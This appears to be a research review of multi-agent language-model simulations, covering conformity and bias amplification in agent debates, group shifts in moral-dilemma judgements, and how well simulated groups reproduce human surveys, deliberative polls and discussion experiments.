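Small individual biases can grow if each agent follows the others. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, adapts a model of magnetism to describe this. For a choice between two options, the equation is:

m(t + 1) = tanh[(λz × m(t) + h ± γ/2) ÷ T] + noise

- *m* is the group's average choice, from −1 (everyone picks one option) to +1 (everyone picks the other), and *t* is the round.
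- λ is conformity, and *z* is the average number of other agents that each agent reads.
- *h* is the preference that comes from the task itself, such as a correct answer. It is zero when neither option is correct.
- γ is the strength of the model's bias. The sign depends on which option it favours.
- *T* is the temperature.

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1 and changes small numbers very little. When the group is nearly balanced, each round therefore multiplies its existing lean by about λz/*T*. If this factor is below 1, the lean fades until only a small effect of the bias remains, and if it is above 1, the lean grows.

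Suppose *h* is zero, *T* is 1 and the bias term γ/2 is 0.05, so an agent on its own picks the favoured option 52% of the time. With λz at 0.5, the share of the group choosing that option settles at 55%. With λz at 2, the share in an evenly split group rises to 52%, 57%, 67%, 81%, 93% and 97% in successive rounds before settling at 98%. This calculation leaves out noise, which in small groups is large enough to blur the threshold and make the change gradual.

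Okawa tested the theory on two tasks with no correct answer. Agents chose between the symbols O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should get a set of duties. They saw only a list of the other agents' answers, with no reasons. The experiments covered 11 models and included a setting that made one option more or less likely. At low temperatures, even weak biases led to near-unanimous groups, but higher temperatures prevented this. Letting agents see fewer peers also weakened the shared bias, as the equation predicts.

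Temperature is an imperfect test of conformity, though, because it also changes what an agent does alone. With λ at zero and the same bias of 0.05, an agent picks the favoured option 52% of the time at a temperature of 1 but 88% at 0.05. At the lower temperature, copies of the model would mostly agree without reading anything. Groups of GPT-4.1 Nano became nearly unanimous at low temperatures, even though Okawa's estimates of λ from the debates were negative for the GPT models, which puts them below the threshold at any temperature.

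The experiments with fewer visible peers are better evidence because they change the interaction directly. Mixing models reduced the effect of the added bias. As that bias varied, the final value of *m* ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three copies of one model, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek. It is still unclear whether the threshold applies to moral and political debates, because agents in those debates also read arguments.

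### Attractor states in long conversations

The equations so far describe opinions as points on a scale, but Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, analysed the text itself. Two agents, one supporting and one opposing, debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar content and style had similar numbers, and then subtracted the average for the topic.

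When both agents used the same model, their messages ended in a region typical of that model across topics. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. The regions also appeared when the agents had no assigned sides, so the debate roles alone did not create them. The attractor Brockers and colleagues estimated was instead a point on an opinion scale, and it differed by topic.

The researchers then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual endpoint:

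pull on A = (A's endpoint with B − A's usual endpoint) · (B's usual endpoint − A's usual endpoint) ÷ (distance between the usual endpoints)²

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. On a single scale, if A usually ends at 2 and B at 6, and A ends at 3 when paired with B, the pull on A is (1 × 4) ÷ 16, or 0.25. A pull of 0 means no movement towards the partner, and 1 means moving all the way to the partner's usual position.

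Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, at 0.27. Its partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does when talking to a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67, but it appears in only one published pairing, with another OpenAI model. Across 17 pairings, the two models' final messages were on average 24% closer together than their usual endpoints. The models also moved in directions unrelated to their partners, by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of the distance between the usual endpoints, so the pull measures only part of the change.

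Agents whose messages grew similar did not always come to hold similar opinions. Ko and Geiping also had the agents rate their own stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move towards neutral from either side, and some GPT agents on the opposing side became more supportive. In some debates, Grok 4.1's messages grew closer to its opponents' while its stance stayed strongly supportive. When the agents had no assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support rather than becoming steadily more extreme. Grok was more supportive and Claude Haiku was slightly opposed.

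## Group discussion and moral judgement

In debates on political questions, which way a group of agents shifts depends heavily on the model and the set-up. For moral questions about harming one person to save several, researchers had a specific direction to test for, because psychologists had already reported that groups of people seem more willing than individuals to accept the harm.

### Sacrificial dilemmas

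In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can prevent a greater harm by harming one person. The harm is indirect in an impersonal dilemma, such as flipping a switch that sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five, and direct in a personal dilemma, such as pushing a man to his death to stop the trolley. People answer the two kinds very differently, even when the same number of lives is at stake. In *Empathy for others' suffering and its mediators in mental health professionals*, 929 of 1,035 participants would flip the switch, but 158 would push the man.

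Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian" and refusing it "deontological". Gawronski, Ng and Dale, in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, describe a conflict between maximising outcomes for the greater good and following moral norms. Utilitarianism as a philosophy demands far more, including equal concern for strangers and a willingness to make personal sacrifices. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that people who accept the sacrifice mostly rely on common-sense moral ideas and do not share this outlook. In these experiments, calling a group "more utilitarian" means only that it finds the harmful act more acceptable.

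### The shift in human groups

In *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, Curseu, Fodor and colleagues (2020) had 221 people decide on ten dilemmas, first alone and then in small groups. The groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less so than their most utilitarian one. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) had groups of four or five people judge dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. The joint judgements were more utilitarian than both sets of private ones, so people did not fully keep the view they had agreed to. The researchers suggest that discussion temporarily eases the emotional burden of breaking a norm.

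The finding is not settled, because two preregistered studies in Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* found evidence against it. Participants rated how acceptable and how morally required both the sacrifice and the refusal were. In groups, they rated both options as more acceptable and less required, and their judgements moved towards the majority opinion. If Germar had measured only the acceptability of the sacrifice, as the main experiment with agents did, the result would have looked like a utilitarian shift.

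### Six models, alone and in groups

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and five open models. Working alone, an agent read a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated the character's decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, ending every message with a rating. Each agent then wrote a private argument and gave a final rating. The agents had names but no personas.

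In one published transcript, two agents discuss a parent in an occupied country who is told to choose which of two children an enemy doctor will use in fatal experiments. If the parent refuses, the doctor will use both. The agents rate how acceptable it is to choose, and their ratings, in order, are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6. In private, one then gives 7 and the other 6. Early on, the second agent calls the choice an act of "moral resilience", and both agents use the phrase repeatedly in later messages. In four of its six messages, the second agent says a higher score might be warranted. Averaging can't produce these ratings, because both agents finish far above either starting point.

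The typical change was much smaller. Keshmirian and colleagues fitted an ordinal regression, which estimates how a condition changes the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. For personal dilemmas the coefficient was 0.594, which means discussion multiplied those odds by about 1.8 (exp(0.594)). If a lone agent had a 30% chance of giving a rating of 4 or more, an agent in a group would have a 44% chance. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. The effect was slightly larger in pairs (0.712) than in groups of three (0.572), but that difference could be due to chance. Keshmirian and colleagues give similar figures on a later poster, 0.635 for personal dilemmas and −0.023 for impersonal ones.

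The models differed a good deal. The last column applies each coefficient to the same invented agent.

| Model | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | A 30% chance alone becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 43% |

GPT-4.1's shift was statistically significant only in the larger groups. The six coefficients come from separate regressions, and five of them exceed the pooled coefficient of 0.594, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact sizes.

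The margins of error are probably too narrow. The regression allows for differences between dilemmas but not between groups, so it treats the ratings of two agents as independent even when they have just persuaded each other to go up to a 6. This is unlikely to overturn the result for personal dilemmas, because the coefficient is nearly 12 times its standard error.

### Consequences, norms and inaction

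A person might accept a sacrifice because they care more about the outcome, care less about the norm against killing, or are less reluctant to act. A standard dilemma can't separate these motives, since all three lead to the same answer. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues developed the CNI model to separate them. It adds versions of the dilemma in which the act does more harm than good, and versions in which a norm requires the act instead of forbidding it, such as when a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient.

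The model has three parameters. *C* is the probability that consequences decide the answer. If they don't, *N* is the probability that the norm decides it. If neither does, *I* is the probability of preferring not to act. The chance of neither consequences nor norms deciding, and of the person acting anyway, is

*R* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

The chance of endorsing the act then depends on the version:

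- The norm forbids the act and the benefits are greater: *C* + *R*
- The norm forbids the act and the harm is greater: *R*
- The norm requires the act and the benefits are greater: *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *R*
- The norm requires the act and the harm is greater: (1 − *C*)*N* + *R*

In this invented example, a person starts with *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5. Each later row changes one parameter by just enough to raise acceptance of the standard dilemma from 40% to 52%.

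| | Forbidden, benefits greater (the standard dilemma) | Forbidden, harm greater | Required, benefits greater | Required, harm greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 40% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| More sensitive to consequences (*C* = 0.36) | 52% | 16% | 84% | 48% |
| Less sensitive to norms (*N* = 0.2) | 52% | 32% | 68% | 48% |
| Less inclined towards inaction (*I* = 0.2) | 52% | 32% | 92% | 72% |

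All three changes have the same entry in the first column and differ only in the other columns. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025) applied this method to people. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but the two did not differ in their sensitivity to norms or their aversion to acting.

Keshmirian and colleagues gave their agents the same type of questionnaire and concluded that models shift similarly but for different reasons. They report that GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 groups both became more willing to break a norm when doing so gave the best outcome, but that Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes. The later poster describes Qwen3 and QwQ as more inclined to act when acting maximises the benefit. It describes Gemma 3 as utilitarian only within moral norms, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma showing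 the largest rise in personal dilemmas, where the act breaks a norm.

These profiles are good evidence that the models did not all change in the same way. The evidence for a contrast with people is weaker. In the first version of the paper, Keshmirian and colleagues compared agents' ratings on each type of scenario separately and did not report estimates of *C*, *N* and *I*. Across all models, ratings rose significantly only where acting both gave the best outcome and respected a norm. The team interpreted this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in people. But in the example above, acceptance in that type of scenario rises to 84% with a higher *C* and to 92% with a lower *I*, so a rise there doesn't show which of the two changed.

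Results from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale are also hard to interpret. The scale, which comes from *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), measures impartial concern for everyone separately from willingness to harm someone for a good end. Keshmirian and colleagues write that impartial concern rose in groups, but their table of results for individual models shows no significant rise, and significant falls in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ. It also shows that willingness to harm rose in five of the six models. If the signs in the table are reversed, impartial concern did rise but willingness to harm fell, so the two did not increase together on either reading.

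Keshmirian and colleagues also looked for an emotional explanation in the agents' wording. A classifier labelled 39% of arguments by lone agents as mainly expressing disgust, compared with 19% in groups, and the share of neutral arguments rose from 37% to 51%. This resembles how discussion is thought to ease people's distress. But an agent that has come to find an act more acceptable will probably describe it with less disgust, whatever changed its rating.

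### Whether discussion caused the shift

The lone agents gave one answer, while agents in groups wrote six messages before their final argument, so the comparison does not control for how much each agent wrote. In the Korean policy debates, agents changed sides almost as often when they wrote alone. The higher ratings could therefore come from an agent building on its own text. In people, extra thought may even have the opposite effect. Nyx Ng and colleagues found that reflecting on reasons made participants more sensitive to norms, as PsyPost reports in *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*.

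Keshmirian and colleagues later added a self-debate, in which one model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning. According to an unsigned summary on the website Paper Notes, self-debate produced no significant shift, but the poster describes the test without giving a result. If the summary is right, longer reasoning alone is not enough to shift ratings. Self-debate is an imperfect comparison with group discussion, however, because telling a model to criticise its own argument could hold ratings down in a way that ordinary discussion does not.

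The instructions also differed. The group prompt set the goal of reaching "a group consensus", and the private prompt at the end mentioned it again, while lone agents had no such goal. A consensus goal would explain why two agents end up with similar ratings, but not why both ratings go up. It could still amplify a small upward drift by giving each agent a reason to match the other's latest increase. Researchers could test this by removing only the sentence about consensus.

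The impersonal dilemmas partly address both problems. Groups discussing them had the same instructions and number of rounds, but their ratings did not rise, so neither feature raises ratings on every dilemma.

Drift towards the middle of the scale could explain both results. Lone agents' average ratings on personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all below the midpoint of 4. If discussion pulls ratings towards neutral, as it did for several models in the debates run by Ko and Geiping, ratings would rise on personal dilemmas and stay the same on any dilemmas that already averaged about 4. But ratings for the dilemma about the two children went well past the midpoint, so drift can't fully explain the results. A good test would use sacrifices that lone agents rate at 5 or 6, since a utilitarian shift should raise those ratings further and a drift towards neutral should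 lower them.

### Shifts in other directions

The composition of the group can reverse the effect. According to the poster, pairs of different models became less accepting of harm than lone agents (coefficient −0.30), while pairs of the same model became more accepting (0.29). Pairs that combined models of different sizes shifted most (1.40). Keshmirian and colleagues also instructed some agents to reason from moral rules and others from outcomes. Pairs of rule-based agents became more utilitarian between the first round and the joint judgement, but pairs with one agent of each kind became less utilitarian.

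The effect also depends on the type of dilemma. When the character causes harm by failing to act, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became significantly less accepting than lone agents. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who discussed how to divide limited resources then chose distributions that favoured the worst off, so people's moral judgements don't always shift towards the largest total benefit either.

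At least in people, accepting harm in textbook dilemmas is a poor guide to ordinary moral views. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* found that people more willing to sacrifice one person were no more impartial on matters such as giving to charities that save lives. In *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020) had 946 people allocate resources. The participants generally preferred equal shares to the largest total, though they chose the largest total more often when doing so reduced harm than when it increased benefits.

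Agents may be more consistent across cases than people, but that needs a separate test. Keshmirian and colleagues found a shift in dilemmas based on historical events (coefficient 2.12), including some in which nobody had to be killed. But these dilemmas still set a harmful act against a greater good. The everyday conflicts that people post on Reddit rarely have that structure, so a group that becomes more willing to accept a sacrifice won't necessarily become more lenient towards an inconsiderate boyfriend.

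Practical decisions also involve considerations that textbook dilemmas leave out. In two simulated ethics committees on the Oxford Uehiro blog, agents with personas debated who should get a ventilator. The same policy won 4–2 both times, but the consequentialist changed sides in the second debate, which had a different membership. A new legal adviser had warned that some options might be unlawful, and the consequentialist counted lawsuits, staff distress and lost public trust among the harms. Each committee debated only once, so the switch could be random, but it illustrates how an agent can keep judging by outcomes and still reach a different verdict when the discussion raises new consequences.

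No one seems to have published a replication of the utilitarian shift on 2026 models. The existing result covers models from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the shift varied widely among them. A replication could settle several of the open questions by having agents rate both the sacrifice and the refusal, and by giving lone agents as many turns as the groups.

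## Comparing simulated groups with real people

Groups of agents and groups of people may both become more accepting of harm in personal dilemmas, but this shared direction of change is a weak reason to let agents stand in for a public. The agents' starting opinions have to match the public's, including the differences between demographic groups and between individuals. Discussion then has to change those opinions in the same direction and by about the same amount as it would in people. Agents also have to be about as responsive as people to what others say, or the simulation can't be used to predict the effect of a new argument or a different mix of participants.

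A match on one of these points can hide a failure on another. Suppose a real panel starts and ends with 60% in favour of a policy. A simulation that falls from 90% to 60% matches the final figure but shows a 30-point drop that the panel didn't. A simulation in which agents start at 60% and never read each other's messages matches both figures, but it would give the same result whatever the agents argued.

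### Starting opinions in Korean surveys

Jang and colleagues compared agents' starting opinions with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. The agents played 640 Korean personas, four for each combination of sex, age band, education and region. Each persona also had a life story. Without any discussion, the agents chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate.

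The gap between personas and survey respondents was calculated separately for each demographic group. Asked whether the environment should come before economic growth, 97% of female personas and 80% of women in the survey chose the environment, a gap of 17 percentage points. Among men, 83% of personas and 57% of survey respondents did, a gap of 26 points. Women were more likely than men to choose the environment in both sets of answers, so the direction of the simulated gender difference was correct.

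Across all groups and questions, the mean gap for the main model, GPT-6-sol, was 29 points. The agents matched the direction of group differences in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in the other 10. Some of the survey's group differences are small enough to be sampling error, so a mismatch there means little. But where the human groups differed by more than five points, the agents got the direction wrong in 19 comparisons and right in 14.

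The table shows how many people and personas chose the first-named position. The people had mostly picked their top choices from five to nine options, so Jang and colleagues also gave the personas the original questionnaire and scored their answers the same way.

| First-named position | People | Personas, two options | Personas, original questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection over economic growth | 68% | 90% | 95% |
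| Stronger enforcement over voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 71% |
| Adapting to climate change over expanding renewables | 70% | 97% | 50% |
| Renewable energy technology over recycling technology | 51% | 12% | 94% |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 61% | 100% | 89% |
| More childcare support over a better curriculum | 58% | 79% | 91% |
| Tax benefits over cash for families | 56% | 11% | 9% |
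| Easier housing loans over more homes set aside for families | 53% | 98% | Too few chose either |

The people were fairly evenly divided on most of these questions, so answering by coin toss would have produced an average gap of about 9 points per question, compared with 31 for the personas. Using the original questionnaire did not close the gap, and it changed some answers drastically. Support for renewable technology over recycling rose from 12% to 94%, so it is hard to say which view these personas held.

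Adding a life story to the personas did not help either. The average gap per question was 41 points with no persona, 30 with personas that gave sex, age, education and region, and 31 when the life story was added. The other five models were 23 to 31 points from the surveys, and none matched the direction of most group differences. In a smaller test with 256 American personas and five questions from Pew surveys, GPT-6-sol was 33 points off. For example, 97% of its personas took the first-named position on abortion, compared with 61% of Americans.

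Averages also hide how much people of the same background disagree. On three of the environmental questions, two Koreans of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two GPT-6-sol personas. A group of such agents therefore has less to disagree about than a group of people with the same demographic make-up.

A researcher can correct the agents' starting opinions by assigning them positions. Jang and colleagues used the survey results to decide which personas were most likely to hold each position, then put three agents on each side. When the prompts did not mention the assigned positions, about half of GPT-6-sol's agents ended up on the side opposite the one they were assigned, and every group finished unanimous on five of the eight questions. Correcting the starting opinions therefore achieves little if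 the agents then drift to the side the model tends to take.

### The Shin-Kori reactor poll

The 2017 Korean deliberative poll offers a test of the whole process of opinion change. The government had suspended construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and a citizens' panel considered whether it should resume. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after the three-day session.

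For each model, Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey. They chose the records to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent received its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not opinion on the reactors. The agents answered a survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six.

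The table gives the share that chose "resume" among those who took a side. For the last column, the researchers disguised the plant's name.

| | Before information | After reading | After discussion | After discussion, name disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 51% |
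| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 43% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting, although GPT-4.1-mini's was so narrow that it is better described as a tie. The panel ended with a clear majority for resuming, and every model's final share for resuming was significantly below the panel's.

After reading the summaries, GPT-6-luna and Qwen were within a few points of the panel's 59%, but their shares had fallen from 70% and 89%, while the panel's had risen slightly. Discussion then moved both models about 18 points further towards halting. It moved GPT-6-sol, DeepSeek and Claude Haiku by only 2 to 3 points, not far from the panel's near-zero change. Most of the final error for these three models was present before the discussion began.

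The agents were better at reproducing which groups were more supportive than at matching each group's level of support. Where two groups in the real survey differed by more than five points, the models put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, a much better record than on the eight policy questions. This may be because these profiles included party affiliation, which the earlier personas lacked. But support among each group's agents differed from support among its real members by 10 to 32 points on average.

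The panel's opinions also changed considerably, even though the 59% held steady. The undecided share fell from 35.8% before members received information to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The balance stayed the same either because the undecided members split in roughly the same proportion as everyone else, or because movements in both directions cancelled out. Only totals are available for the later surveys, so nobody can trace individual members to find out which.

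The main survey made agents pick a side even when the person they represented had not, which may explain part of the initial gap. When Jang and colleagues offered a third option, between 11% and 67% of agents were undecided at first, depending on the model. After the debate, the range was 0% to 27%, with Claude Haiku at the top. GPT-4.1-mini was closest to the panel at first, with 37% undecided, and DeepSeek was closest at the end, with 2%.

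Discussion with other agents did not reliably bring the results closer to the panel's. Agents that wrote alone finished within 9 points of those that debated, and in four of the six models they finished closer to the panel. Telling the agents their respondents' real first answers raised the final shares to between 43% and 54%, but mostly because agents took the side they were told to take. Among those whose own view after reading differed from the answer they were given, 88% to 100% ended on the given side.

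### Knowledge of the result and a thinner session

A model may have read about a past poll during training. When Jang and colleagues asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers then repeated the simulation after renaming the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2", removing the date and replacing the names of nearby places. They kept the arguments and figures.

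With the plant's name disguised, no model's final share came more than 2 points closer to the panel's, and the shares for GPT-6-sol, Claude Haiku and GPT-6-luna moved further away, by 7, 17 and 26 points. Knowing the outcome therefore does not explain the failure to match the panel. One would expect that knowledge to push agents towards the right answer, and in these three models it may have done so. The real name could also have brought up other things the models had learned about the plant, so the test doesn't prove that they were using the result. Claude Haiku's 51% before information was the only starting share within the margin of error of the panel's, and it fell to 34% with the name disguised. Anyone who validates a simulation against a past event should also run it under invented names, because a close match under the real ones may be partly recall.

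The simulated session also included much less information and discussion than the panel's three days of presentations, questions and moderated discussion. Each agent read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and spoke three times, for two to four sentences each time. The summaries were equal in length but may not have been equally persuasive, and support for resuming fell in five of the six models after agents read them. A fuller session might have produced different changes, but it could not have affected the opinions agents gave before receiving any information, which already differed significantly from the panel's in five of the six models.

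### Convergence in DEBATE

DEBATE provides hundreds of outcomes to compare with simulations, whereas one poll provides a single outcome that a simulation could match by luck. Chuang and colleagues recruited 2,832 Americans in 708 groups of four, and 697 groups remained after they removed incomplete or unusable sessions. Each volunteer met the other three members one at a time. At each meeting, both wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes. The researchers therefore know exactly what each person had read before writing anything.

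Each volunteer had a counterpart agent, which was given that person's demographic details, initial rating, explanation and first post. In the easier of two tests, the agent continues a conversation that real people wrote. In the harder one, called full dynamics simulation, the agents write everything after the first posts, so any error affects the messages that follow. The results below come from the harder test.

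In groups that the researchers set aside for testing, the standard deviation of people's private ratings fell by 0.10, compared with 0.34 for agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. These results cover about 100 of the 107 topics. A few topics, such as astrology, are factual, but most concern politics, morality and society, so a shared drift towards scientific facts can't be the main explanation for the convergence.

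People moved little towards each other. When Chuang and colleagues fitted DeGroot's averaging rule to the human data, the best fit gave a weight of 0.92 to a person's own private opinion and 0.08 to the partner's public one. Someone at 2 who met a partner at 5 would move only to 2.2. Even with these weights, the rule made public opinions converge too much, by 0.37 compared with 0.08 in the human groups. Averaging can only bring opinions together, whereas real people sometimes move apart.

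One exchange about the news media shows how far an agent's opinion can move. A volunteer who thought mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires first rated the claim that news organisations were doing a good job at 1, the strongest disagreement. The volunteer still called them very biased in the third round, but the agent built from this person announced "a change of heart" and finished at 6.

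Simulated groups can also shift in the wrong direction on average. In a subset of 39 groups discussing seven topics, people's private ratings fell by an average of 0.36 points, towards disagreement with the statement, while the agents' ratings rose by 0.14. A simulated group could therefore converge as much as a real one but on a different opinion.

The excess convergence also appeared when human annotators scored the text: across 20 groups, the spread of final opinions fell by 0.11 among people and 0.33 among agents. It persisted when the researchers set the temperature to 0 or 1. Removing the initial opinion and first post from the agents' memory made it much larger: in groups using GPT-4o-mini, the fall in private spread grew from 0.32 to 0.59. This is further evidence that a visible record of an agent's earlier view keeps it from changing its opinion, here on contested topics and without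 an instruction to support one side.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that agents converge too much because they respond too strongly to their partners. They compared each participant's change of opinion with the initial gap between that participant's opinion and their first partner's. People tended to move toward their partner, and Llama agents did so more strongly. But this comparison alone can't establish a peer effect, because people who give an unusual first rating tend to move closer to their partners anyway. DEBATE also has no group of volunteers who thought about the topic on their own, so it can't show how much of the human movement depended on discussion.

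### Fine-tuning on human messages

Chuang and colleagues then trained three small models to produce the messages people had written. Each training example contained what a volunteer had seen before replying, followed by the real reply. Llama was trained on 17,057 examples. The researchers tested the models on new groups discussing topics from the training data, and separately on 32 topics they had left out of training.

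The table gives the average change in spread, so a more negative number means more convergence. Each model's figure before fine-tuning comes first.

| | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups, public posts | −0.09 | −0.18 → −0.11 | −0.33 → −0.15 | −0.35 → −0.12 |
| New groups, private ratings | −0.10 | −0.35 → −0.06 | −0.58 → −0.08 | −0.48 → −0.22 |
| New topics, public posts | −0.11 | −0.10 → −0.08 | −0.46 → −0.27 | −0.56 → −0.25 |
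| New topics, private ratings | −0.08 | −0.47 → −0.12 | −0.67 → −0.30 | −0.62 → −0.20 |

Before fine-tuning, agents converged more than people in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except Llama's public posts on new topics. In public posts among new groups, Llama's agents converged more than people, but the difference was small compared with the reported standard errors. The evidence that agents converge more is much stronger in the private ratings and for the other two models.

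Fine-tuning clearly reduced the excess convergence. On familiar topics, Llama and Qwen ended within 0.04 of people in private ratings, with Llama converging slightly too little. People converge so little that a useful baseline is a simulation in which the spread of opinions never changes, which would score zero. On new topics, only the fine-tuned Llama was closer to people than this baseline. The fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral were further away, both in public and in private. Researchers therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model's improvements on familiar topics will carry over to a new policy question.

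A model can also match the average change and still predict individual groups poorly. After fine-tuning, Llama's error for the change in a single group's private spread fell from 0.80 to 0.56 on familiar topics, which is still more than five times the average human change. Some groups converge while others move apart, and these errors largely cancel in an average over more than a hundred groups. Predictions of individuals improved more. The average error in a person's final private rating fell from 1.81 points to 0.98, which is still about one step on the scale, or the difference between "lean agree" and "probably agree".

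These are short text conversations between American strangers, and the three fine-tuned models are small. Human messages evidently contain information about how much people's opinions change, and the models' original training did not teach them to use it. Nobody has shown that the same fine-tuning would help in a three-day deliberation, or in a country without such records.

### Groups solving a logic puzzle

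If agents converged too much only on opinions, the cause might be how models handle controversial subjects. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested groups on a problem with a correct answer. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards, each showing a letter or a number, and decide which to turn over to check a rule such as "a card with a vowel has an even number on the back". For this rule, the correct choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, and most people get it wrong at first.

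Shao took 100 recorded discussions among people and gave each participant's initial answer to an agent. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model in an ordinary chat mode or a reasoning mode. In the main version, Shao instructed agents to defend their initial answers and repeated those answers to them at every turn. For the 45 discussions in which every person had posted at least one message, 51% of human groups finished with identical answers, compared with 85% of agent groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

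The share of human groups that reached consensus depends heavily on how a researcher counts people who never posted. About a fifth of the people were silent, while almost every agent posted. If silent members keep their last recorded answer, 24% of the 100 human groups reached consensus. Counting only people who posted raises this to 57%. Using the lower figure would make the gap between people and agents look roughly twice as large. Shao chose the 45-group comparison after seeing the results, which is normally a reason for caution, but a comparison based on the answers people had submitted gave nearly the same gaps.

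Because the puzzle has a known answer, Shao could also distinguish groups that agreed on the right answer from groups that agreed on a wrong one. One version replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that agents could not just recall the familiar solution. Another version hid the agents' messages from one another. The percentages in the table are out of all 100 groups.

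| | Chat mode: agreed | Chat mode: agreed on a wrong answer | Reasoning mode: agreed | Reasoning mode: agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 86% | 32% | 96% | 12% |
| Reworded puzzle | 80% | 43% | 99% | 74% |
| Original puzzle, other agents' messages hidden | 31% | 5% | 91% | 0% |

Rewording the puzzle barely changed how often the reasoning agents agreed, but it made them agree mostly on wrong answers. With a contested question, a researcher would see only the agreement rates of 96% and 99%.

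The last row shows that the two modes reached agreement differently. Reasoning agents mostly arrived at the same solution separately, much as the agents in the Korean policy debates drifted to the same side on their own. Chat agents relied on each other's messages. In a matched comparison, their agreement was 87% when they could read those messages and 31% when they could not, while wrong agreement was 32% and 5%. So simulated groups can agree too often either because the agents are alike or because they follow each other, and the final consensus rate does not show which.

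Shao also replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question without a correct answer, and the agents converged less than the students had. Twenty Japanese students took part in five groups. The average opinions of those who had looked for jobs and those who hadn't were 2.59 apart before the students read about the issue and 0.60 apart after discussion. In two of the three versions of the prompt, the agents closed only about a third as much of the gap as the students did. This is weak evidence against the pattern in DEBATE, since the study had few students and one run per version. It also measured the distance between two subgroups, which is different from the spread within a discussion group. Still, the result is a reason not to correct for excess convergence by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulation, since agents may converge too little on some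 questions.

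## Checking robustness and deciding what a simulation can show

A simulation may resemble a human group in one set-up but not after the researcher rewrites the personas or moves to a newer model. A result is robust if it holds under reasonable changes unrelated to the research question. These include changes to the wording of the prompt, the version of the model, how many earlier messages agents can see, how many posts they read at a time, and the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random draws.

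### Small choices with large effects

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to vary such choices before drawing conclusions. Their most extreme example comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The persona described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often if the persona was written as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was about 1 point.

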